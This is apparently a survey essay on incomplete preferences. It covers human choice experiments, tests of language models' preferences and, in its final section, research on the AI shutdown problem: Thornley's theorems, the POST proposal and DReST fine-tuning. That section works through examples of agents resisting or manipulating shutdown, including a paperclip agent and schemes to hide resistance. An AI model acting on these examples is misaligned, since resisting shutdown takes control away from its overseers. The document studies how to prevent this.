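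Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, had already tried to rule out complete preferences more directly. They let people choose between a risky bet, with known odds, and an ambiguous bet, with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance. The risky bet's expected utility doesn't depend on the unknown odds. Many theories of ambiguity aversion imply that mixing such a bet with an ambiguous one gives no protection against the ambiguity, a property called certainty independence. About half the participants made choices that are inconsistent with any complete preferences that have this property.

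These participants might still have had complete preferences that lacked the property, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to test for that. About half the participants behaved as a generalisation of Bewley's model of incomplete preferences predicts. Cettolin and Riedl report that mistakes, intransitive indifference and a tendency to misjudge probabilities could not explain the pattern, and that it persisted when they changed the prize.

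*Difficult Decisions* supports the same conclusion with a different method. It identifies choices that very general theories of complete preferences rule out, and its payment scheme rewards participants for honest answers. Most choices that expected utility theory could not explain were inconsistent with these theories too, and the people who made them also tended to randomise deliberately.

These two designs give better evidence of gaps in preferences than randomising alone. But both use bets with unknown odds, which people may be unable to rank because they have no definite beliefs about the odds. The graduate could not weigh music against prosperity, and neither design measures how common that problem is.

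### Saying that one does not know

The simplest way to test whether people's preferences are complete is to ask them. Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 people online and had them compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

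Nielsen and Rigotti gave participants a reason to answer carefully by telling them that an algorithm would use their answers to predict which of two other gambles they preferred, and that they might receive the predicted gamble as a bonus. The algorithm would ignore any comparison that participants said they could not make. Participants who guessed therefore risked receiving a gamble they did not want.

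Of these participants, 39 percent said at least once that they did not know, and they averaged only 3.3 such answers in 50 comparisons. Across all participants, this was the answer in about 3 percent of comparisons. Almost as many new participants who knew the exact odds, 37 percent, gave this answer at least once.

In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people did not use "I don't know" to mean they were indifferent. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and under 1 percent said they did not know. People also reported indifference mostly when the gambles had similar payoffs, and said they did not know mostly when the payoffs were very different. Philosophers' examples of hard choices also involve very different options. Another check was less informative. Someone who cannot rank two gambles should not prefer the second to an improved version of the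 first. People's answers mostly fit this rule, but they fit it just as often when people had reported indifference.

Indifference is common enough to distort the results if participants have no way to express it. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and typically had more than three indifferences between different goods. The paper's early version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), covered 282 people choosing bundles of gift cards, some of whom did not have to choose at all. It compared utility maximisation with two models of incomplete preferences. When the models allowed for indifference, at least one of the three fitted most people's choices well.

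### How the estimates vary

Nielsen and Rigotti also review older experiments that asked people whether they were sure. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen and colleagues let participants answer "I do not know", but then made the choice for them. In 2015, Robin Cubitt and colleagues let participants mark the rows of a list where they were unsure, but also required them to name a single switching point, which alone determined their payment. The two studies' results are at opposite ends of the range.

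| Method | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Saying "I do not know", after which the experimenter chooses (Cohen) | About 10% |
| Paying to defer a choice of headset (Costa-Gomes and colleagues) | 35% |
| Saying one does not know, with the answer left out of the estimate (Nielsen and Rigotti) | 39% |
| Behaving as a model of gaps predicts with unknown odds (Cettolin and Riedl) | About 50% |
| Randomising over a range at least once (Agranov and Ortoleva) | 79% |
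| Marking rows as unsure, with no effect on payment (Cubitt) | 87% |

Part of the variation probably comes from the consequences of admitting indecision. Few people admitted to being undecided when doing so meant losing control of the outcome, but most did when it didn't affect their pay. The number and difficulty of the questions also matter, because most of these figures count someone who shows a gap in their preferences once the same as someone who shows one constantly.

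Nielsen and Rigotti report two higher figures that are easy to misread. In one treatment, 76 percent of participants said at least once that they did not know, but some of the payoffs were hidden and others required awkward arithmetic. Anyone might fail to rank 14 dollars and an unknown sum against 14 dollars and a different unknown sum. The result shows that people will say they do not know when they lack information, not that their preferences are incomplete.

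The other figure, 98 percent, includes everyone who stated a strict preference and then chose the opposite when they had to choose. Such reversals occurred in 14 percent of the comparisons where people had stated a strict preference. But people with complete preferences also make mistakes. If each had a 5 percent chance of a mistake in each of 45 comparisons, about 90 percent of them would reverse a preference at least once. In fact, when one gamble paid more whatever happened, participants failed to report a preference for it in 11 percent of cases. Reversals were also most common on the questions that other people said they could not answer, with correlations of about 0.8, which is more telling. Those questions were evidently hard, although hard questions can produce errors as well as gaps in preferences.

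Forcing people to choose also made them less consistent. Their forced choices violated transitivity in 4.0 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for the strict preferences they reported when they did not have to choose. Still, Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices usually approximate people's tastes well, because gaps in preferences were rare in these simple gambles.

A better estimate would be hard to get by fitting models to choices. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference*, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) prove that checking whether someone's choices fit some incomplete preference is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. A model that allows incomplete preferences also fits more patterns of choice than one that doesn't, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

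The experiments indicate that at least a substantial minority of people cannot rank some pairs of simple gambles or goods, though most of these people can rank nearly all the pairs they see. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on careers.

### Rational arbitrariness

People with incomplete preferences still have to act, and some of what economists regard as bias may be a sensible way of doing so. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, defend this view by dividing a decision into two phases. A person first works out which options she prefers (evaluation) and then decides what to do, including when evaluation has left options unranked (implementation).

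They recommend two policies for the second phase. A conservative person keeps what she has unless she prefers something else, as in Bewley's rule of inertia. A coherently arbitrary person may first choose at random, but then treats that choice as a precedent, much as Williams proposed for indeterminate preferences. Together, the policies can explain four well-known anomalies.

| Anomaly | What people do | Principle that could explain it |
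|---|---|---|
| Endowment effect | Ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it | Trade only at a price that is clearly good |
| Status quo maintenance | Keep an option they might not have chosen afresh | Switch only to something preferable |
| Sunk cost effect | Continue with something because they have already paid for it | Avoid ending up with less than they could have kept |
| Coherent arbitrariness | Start from an arbitrary valuation, as in experiments on anchoring, and make later ones fit it | Treat an arbitrary choice as a precedent |

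Suppose a mug is worth between 5 and 10 dollars to someone, and she cannot be more precise. She will sell it only for 10 dollars or more if she owns it, and pay no more than 5 for it if she does not. Her selling and buying prices differ although her preferences have not changed.

As an example of a sunk cost, suppose she has bought a concert ticket for 50 dollars and now has no preference between going and staying at home. If she stays at home, she will be 50 dollars poorer than if she had spent the same evening there without buying a ticket. Going to the concert avoids that outcome, just as staying in the orchestra kept the graduate from returning to her old job on worse pay. The argument applies only while she has no preference. If she has a fever and would clearly rather stay at home, the price of the ticket gives her no reason to go, and going because she paid for it would still be the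 sunk cost fallacy.

The economist Michael Mandler developed much of this reasoning earlier. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), he argues that economists who let preferences change with what people own can no longer judge whether a decision made someone better or worse off. Fixed but incomplete preferences avoid this problem. In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), he adds that the conservative policy is enough to protect people with incomplete preferences from harm.

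The usual explanation of the endowment effect is loss aversion, the idea that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. On that view, an owner values the mug more because selling it would be a loss. Conservatism predicts a difference in prices even when nobody owns the mug, as long as people are reluctant to commit to a claim about what they would choose.

Sher and colleagues tested this prediction on 470 undergraduates, who looked at a picture of a university mug and answered one of four questions. Some imagined owning the mug and named the lowest price they would sell it for, and others named the highest price they would pay for it. The rest imagined choosing between the mug and a sum of money. Half of them gave the amount above which they would take the money, and half gave the amount below which they would take the mug.

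| Situation | Take the money above | Take the mug below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or buying | $11.23 | $7.02 | $4.21 |
| Choosing, with nothing owned | $9.50 | $7.36 | $2.14 |

Loss aversion does not predict the difference in the second row, since those students had no mug to lose. It may still explain part of the effect, because the difference was about twice as large when ownership was involved, but the study was too imprecise to show whether ownership added to it. The questions were also hypothetical, and each student answered only one, so the averages cannot show that any particular student had a gap.

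Sher and colleagues modelled their questions on an Italian study of the word "tall". People asked for the smallest height that makes a man tall answered 181.5 centimetres on average, while people asked for the greatest height at which a man is not tall answered 160.5. The resemblance between these answers and those about the mug supports the idea that people avoid arbitrary claims. It also fits Broome's view, because "tall" is a standard example of a vague word, and a student whose preferences were complete but indeterminate might answer the mug questions in the same way.

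The general idea does not require a rational justification. Gal had argued in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that people with fuzzy preferences stay as they are because they have no motive to change. A reader of the online essay *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* objected that gaps in preferences are not needed either. If trading has a small drawback, such as the risk of feeling foolish, people with complete preferences will also turn down slightly favourable trades. That could explain buyers' and sellers' prices, but not the answers of students who had nothing to trade.

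Sher and colleagues also used simulations to compare the policies. Each simulated trader held two goods and preferred one good to another only if the first was at least as good on two qualities and better on one. Over 50 rounds, pairs of traders with the same preferences received the same offers but followed different policies.

Traders who chose at random wherever they had no preference often ended up with clearly worse goods than traders who followed precedents. The reverse never happened. Traders who kept the status quo did almost as well as those who followed precedents. The precedent followers got a clearly better result in only 0.34 percent of runs, by taking rare chances to trade up. But this small advantage depended on perfect memory. When traders had a 1 percent chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, those who kept what they had sometimes did better, and at 10 percent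 their lead grew sharply.

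## Tests of language models' preferences

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer thousands of questions about what they would choose. Several groups have used these answers to test whether models' preferences satisfy the axioms of utility theory. Here a "preference" is only a pattern in a model's answers and need not involve wanting anything. Most of these tests share the drawback of ordinary choice experiments on people, because the model has to choose one of the options.

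### Confidence in forced choices

Much of the later work responds to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to get a probability of the model choosing each option.

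They then fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

Larger models gave more lopsided answers, and their answers fitted these utilities better. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of sampled triples contained preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this greater confidence as a form of emerging completeness, though they call it a proxy and admit that confident answers could still be arbitrary.

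Confidence is a poor measure of whether an agent's preferences are complete. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences, but it might choose each option half the time and so show no confidence. An agent with preferential gaps can show high confidence if it has a regular way of picking. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might have such gaps, but their prompt gives a model no way to express one.

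Developers train models on the judgements of people who compare pairs of answers, and these people usually can't call two answers incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show how such forced choices affect a rational person. They suppose that the person has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, averages them with a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next.

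For example, the graduate's utilities are (10, 2) for law (A), (11, 3) for law with a raise (A+), and (2, 10) for the clarinet (B). Suppose the weight on her first utility function varies with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Forced choice | Average weight 0.5 | Average weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 100% | 100% |
| A over B | 50% | 98% |
| A+ over B | 89% | 99.9% |

With an average weight of 0.5, she keeps reversing her choice between law and the clarinet, and an observer who assumes she has one utility function will attribute the reversals to error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her choices will look noisy to this observer, most of all where her two utility functions conflict. In their model, an AI assistant that treats her as error-prone and has no uncertainty about her utilities never defers to her.

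With an average weight of 0.6, she seems to firmly prefer law. Yet her two utility functions and the gap between law and the clarinet are the same in both columns. Forced choices can therefore make her incomplete preferences look careless or complete, depending on how she picks.

### Keeping to the menu

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, define completeness in a way that is even further from the axiom. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single label. A model's completeness score is the total probability it gives to the available labels. If the labels are "A" and "B", and a model gives them 60 percent and 39 percent, it scores 0.99.

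Ten of the 12 models scored above 0.96, which shows that they followed the instruction to name an option. A model that always answered "A" would score 1, while one that always replied that it could not rank the portfolios would score 0.

Buchanan and Foster also offered each model the same portfolio under both labels. Their reflexivity score is 1 if the model chooses the labels equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

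| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 |

Seven models scored below 0.02 for reflexivity, so when given two identical portfolios, each was almost certain to choose a particular one. Presenting the options in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, cancels much of this bias, but it also makes a model that always answers "A" look perfectly indifferent.

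The bias mattered little when the portfolios clearly differed. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and a single risk-averse utility function explained most of the variation in the answers of the open-weight models, which anyone can download. These results are reasonable evidence of a stable ranking of portfolios. The strength of the models' preferences was less stable, since adding a third portfolio worse than the other two changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other.

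### Several orderings in one model

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels.

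Suppose a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z, each at least half the time. If its answers came from one ranking plus independent noise, it would choose X over Z at least as often as it made either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B instead tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues could reject a single noisy ranking in nearly every case, and the violations persisted when they held the wording and order fixed.

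They propose that each answer comes from one of several transitive rankings. If a language model is equally likely to use X ≻ Y ≻ Z, Y ≻ Z ≻ X or Z ≻ X ≻ Y, it will choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. Their statistical model also treats some answers as coin tosses, because language models often refuse to choose in ethical cases and may then report picking at random. In most cases, this statistical model predicted answers to unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

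A mixture of rankings resembles the sets of utility functions that represent incomplete preferences, but the graduate prefers one career to another only if all her rankings agree. A model that draws a new ranking for each answer might have complete preferences each time, but different ones. This makes it easier to exploit than the graduate. If it is equally likely to use either of her utility functions, it will swap A+ for B half the time, and then B for A half the time. It has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the worse legal job, which the graduate can avoid by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down.

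The results on factual tasks are the best reason not to count these rankings as evidence of gaps. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of about 2.4 rankings for the moral dilemmas but 4.9 for city populations, where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which reflects confusion about a fact. Several rankings of moral dilemmas could reflect conflicting values, but the method cannot distinguish this from confusion.

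It also doesn't rule out dependence on context. Wording and order can't explain the remaining cycles, but a model may weigh different considerations depending on which two people it is comparing. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from errors correlated across comparisons, and have no independent check on the rankings they infer. Their results are strong evidence against a single noisy ranking, but much weaker evidence for incomplete preferences.

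### Letting models decline

A few studies have let models give an answer other than picking one option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two answers made up 48.2 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the model. By comparison, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants said they did not know about 3 percent of the time when comparing gambles.

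The difference is weak evidence about gaps, because the questions were so different. "Depends" can mean only that the question leaves out facts. For example, whether truthfulness matters more than privacy may well depend on whose secret is at stake. Mahajan and colleagues also used detailed dilemmas, which supply more of the facts. On these, the Llama models still usually chose, while small Mistral models almost always gave a neutral answer. Neutral answers to a detailed dilemma are better evidence of a gap, although a model might also have learned in training to avoid taking sides.

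Some of the forced answers do seem not to reflect a preference. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values by each model's direct comparisons and again by its choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the direct comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below because so few definite choices remained.

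Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell give a clearer example in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a neutral point, it consistently valued them equally. The ranking of nationalities therefore depended on GPT-4o being forced to choose. However, valuing lives equally is a form of indifference rather than a gap in GPT-4o's preferences.

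Forcing a choice does not always have such a large effect. In the tests of social bias in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), adding a "Skip" option rarely changed models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. *GYROval* (2026) reviews similar comparisons and finds that researchers disagree about whether forced choice strengthens or weakens the tendencies they measure.

### A near relative of the sweetening test

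Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, come closest to a sweetening test. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, much as Broome orders versions of the legal career. Another model checked the order. The tested models then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

Ajayi and colleagues call a model coherent on a series if improving an outcome never makes the model choose it less often over the same alternative. The table shows the share of series on which each of three versions of GPT-5.4 was coherent, with and without reasoning before answering.

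| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, so these results do not show that coherence improves steadily with size. However, the test is strict, since a single fall from 50 to 48 percent is enough to fail a series.

Ajayi and colleagues interpret a failure as a violation of transitivity. If a model chooses A over B, A+ over A, and B over A+, they conclude that its preferences are circular. But a model with a gap between B and both versions of A could make the same choices without circular preferences, by picking arbitrarily whenever B was an option. Because the model had to choose, its answers cannot show which explanation is right. A model with a gap might also pass, if it chose B over each version of A exactly half the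 time.

A model with a gap in its preferences should at least choose consistently when the outcome is very bad or very good, and erratically over a range in between. Ordinary noise around a close comparison would look similar, so a better test would also offer the answers "equally good" and "I cannot rank them", and state all the relevant facts. It would also need to give the model a reason to answer carefully, as Nielsen and Rigotti did for people. None of these studies does all of this while also testing small improvements to an option.

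### Reasoning about a given ranking

A model with complete preferences may still have to act for people whose preferences are incomplete. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B could identify when a person's stated preferences leave a question open. The tests measure reasoning about preferences given in the prompt, not the models' own preferences.

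If somebody ranks four items a, b, c and d from best to worst, her ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers the pair a and d to the pair b and c, because the first pair contains both the best item and the worst. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held one item and the other held 20. They usually didn't mention that they were making an assumption, and counting the answers that did mention it as correct hardly changed the results.

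The models made different mistakes when the prompt listed only some comparisons between single items. Such a list ranks two items only if a chain of stated comparisons connects them. Claude and Gemini often either ranked unconnected items anyway, for instance by counting how many items each one beat, or rejected the list as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too early and called items incomparable when a chain did connect them.

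Adding "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer helped Gemini recognise open questions, but Claude then also chose it for questions that had an answer. Letting the models write and run code removed their errors on long lists of preferences. Code did not help with bundles, because the models wrote the same unjustified assumption into their programs and got every open question wrong.

An open question in these tests does not always mean that the person's preferences have a gap. She may have a definite preference between the bundles, but the prompt leaves it out. A model that answers "not enough information" has identified a missing fact about her, which is different from identifying that she has no preference.

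### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise a hard choice. Many such agents combine their objectives into one score. A self-driving car, for example, may add up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort and delay, and take the route with the lowest total. Like a single utility function, such a score ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equal, so it cannot represent a gap in preferences.

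Other systems keep the objectives separate and list every option that no alternative beats on all of them, but this does not identify hard choices either. The list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since the cake does better on one objective, yet nobody would find that choice hard. It could also include two options that are equally good overall. Looking for choices where the system gives each option a probability of about one half also fails, because indifference and ignorance produce the same split.

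This argument is convincing for a system that acts on a single fixed score. Wang doubts that it applies directly to language models, which predict text and do not optimise over the options they discuss, but says that no study has shown them recognising incommensurable options. The results above are consistent with that, but they do not show that language models cannot do it. GPT-5.2 correctly left many comparisons open in other people's partial rankings, and its mistakes there came from calling too many items incomparable.

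Wang also holds that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This is true of the forced choices in most of these studies, but it seems too strong as a general claim. As a remedy, Wang proposes an agent with several scoring functions, each weighing the objectives slightly differently, that has a preference only when all the functions agree. If this agent could report its indecision, the sweetening test would distinguish it from an indifferent one.

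The rankings that Chawla and colleagues infer somewhat resemble Wang's scoring functions, but without the requirement that they agree. A language model might therefore need only a way to compare its own repeated answers and report when they conflict, though the city population results suggest that these conflicts would often reflect confusion. Some developers have also trained gaps in preferences directly into agents to make them easier to shut down.

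## Training agents to lack preferences about when they are shut down

An AI agent that would rather keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that would rather stop early has a reason to make them do it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that these requirements are hard to combine, and proposes giving the agent gaps in its preferences as a solution.

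### The shutdown theorem

Suppose there is some chance that somebody will press an agent's shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, act to lower that chance, or press the button itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six assumptions behind one of the theorems.

| Assumption | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Menu independence | Other options on the menu do not affect how the agent ranks two options |
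| Transitivity | Its weak preferences are transitive, as expected utility theory requires |
| Monotonicity | It likes a higher chance of something it prefers |
| Indifference to neutral shifts | Moving probability between results it likes equally makes no difference to it |
| Backward induction | It predicts its later choices and takes them into account |
| Indifference to tampering | It cares what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself |

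Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably act to prevent the press. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects after a press will press the button itself. An agent that does neither must therefore have no preference between the two outcomes.

An agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it is shut down, because it would have to be exactly indifferent between a shorter run and a longer one, and any small improvement to either would end that indifference. If the agent likes paperclips, adding one to the longer run would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and adding one to the shorter run would give it a reason to seek shutdown. Agents will also make some sacrifices to get their way, and *The Shutdown Problem* shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate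 the shutdown button.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies to the dangerous case, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on could do serious harm. An agent that cares about what people want will also not be indifferent to tampering with the button after such a request. The theorem therefore supports fears of a catastrophe only if the agent badly misunderstands what people want or cares little about it.

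Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, treats the proposal as a third line of defence, for use if developers fail both to make an agent want what they want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. A history is everything an agent does up to its shutdown. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST agent that cares only about paperclips prefers making ten paperclips to making nine if both histories last an hour, but has no preference between making nine in an hour and making a million in a year.

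The graduate will come to prefer the law firm if it offers enough money, but a POST agent never comes to prefer one history to another of a different length, however good or bad one of them becomes. The histories of each length form a class of the kind in Petersen's result on trammelling. Thornley relies on the agent keeping to its plans to protect it from exploitation.

Thornley argues that a POST agent would not resist shutdown at random, even though it has no preference about how long it runs. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability, so it chooses between gambles with the same possible lengths. Under an additional principle, it will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another, just as someone with no preference between the flavours on an ice cream shop's wheel will not bribe the vendor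 to bias the spin.

In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it runs for only one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length, and allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length.

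Comparing options length by length gives no answer when one is better for short histories and another for long ones. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule that settles these cases, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions change the chances of each length. If paperclips count equally whatever the length, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The rule ranks every pair of gambles with the same possible lengths, and the agent should face only those choices once it is in use, so its preferences over its real options are complete. Gaps in its preferences show up only in training, when it chooses between histories of definite lengths, but they are the reason it later ignores the chances of each length.

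The argument assumes that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown, and Thornley discusses cases where it may not have to. An agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. It might also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if it gets good news, since this would make its longer histories better on average. In one example, a robot built for this purpose raises the average payoff of the longer histories from 2.5 to 3.3. Thornley expects such schemes to be rare because they take resources, and easy to spot because the agent would not use extra resources to hide them.

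### A reward for varying the length

To train a POST agent, developers need to reward it for choosing at random between lengths while still doing well at whichever length it chooses. Thornley and co-authors designed a reward for this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of runs in environments that look the same to it, and collects coins. For each coin it receives

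reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

- c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a history of the length it has chosen.
- i is the number of the current run.
- a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose this length.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If the agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times before the current run. The exponent is positive, which reduces the reward, if the agent has chosen the present length more often than that, and negative if less often.

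Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, (i − 1)/k is 1. If it chooses the short length again, a is 2, so the multiplier is 0.9¹ = 0.9. If it switches, a is 0 and the multiplier is 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11.

The penalty grows with repetition. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chose the same length would receive an average multiplier of about 0.5, while one that tossed a fair coin each time would average slightly more than 1. Strict alternation would also avoid the penalty, so the training forces the agent to randomise by preventing it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before.

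Two measures show whether the training has worked. Let P(l) be the probability that the agent's history has length l, C(l) the average value of the coins it collects in histories of that length, and M(l) the highest average that any policy could achieve at that length.

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × C(l)/M(l)

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of history length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. At a neutrality of 0.75, the agent chooses one length about 79% of the time. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length of its history.

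In one small example, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short history, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. Without the discount that the experiments apply to later coins, three policies would score as follows.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delays shutdown and takes the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Delays half the time and takes the best coin either way | 1 | 1 | 3 |
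| Delays half the time, but then collects nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Experiments in gridworlds and with language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) first tested DReST in gridworlds, small mazes of square cells. They trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, and compared them with networks that received an ordinary reward for coins. They then tested all the networks in mazes not used in training.

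| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones. The ordinary agents did better in the training mazes, so a likely explanation is that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those mazes.

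Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short history, and a good and a bad long one. The models then answered 500 prompts about kinds of task not in the training set.

A further 500 prompts tested whether the models would accept a lower score at every history length to influence their own shutdown. One option left the chances of shutdown unchanged. The other made a longer history more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score for each length, much like resisting in the paperclip example. The training prompts had contained only definite histories, with no probabilities.

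| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Llama started below one half and moved further away from it, so the models did not just become more random. But an agent that never gave something up to influence its shutdown would score 0 on the third row, and Qwen would still give something up about three times in ten if it answered by sampling from these probabilities.

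In control prompts where influencing shutdown also improved the score for every length, Qwen usually chose to influence it, as it should. When doing so left the score unchanged, Qwen chose it about half the time. Llama tended not to choose it in either case, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid the option that influences shutdown, whatever its effect on the score.

Toy environments can fairly test whether the reward produces the intended pattern of choice and whether that pattern carries over to new cases, and DReST mostly succeeded in them. But the networks in the mazes were far too simple to resist shutdown, and the language models chose between written options rather than carrying out a task that someone then interrupted. The case for the proposal also depends on POST being easier to instil reliably than good goals. Cullen and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, along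 with tests of whether agents that ignore the chances of shutdown are useful in the ordinary sense.

### Random choice and the sweetening test

These papers define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition of lacking a preference is narrower than the usual idea of a gap. If the graduate settled every hard choice by taking the legal job, she would count as preferring it. Someone who followed Bewley's rule of inertia would count as preferring whatever she already had. Thornley uses "preference" in this technical sense because only the agent's behaviour matters for shutdown.

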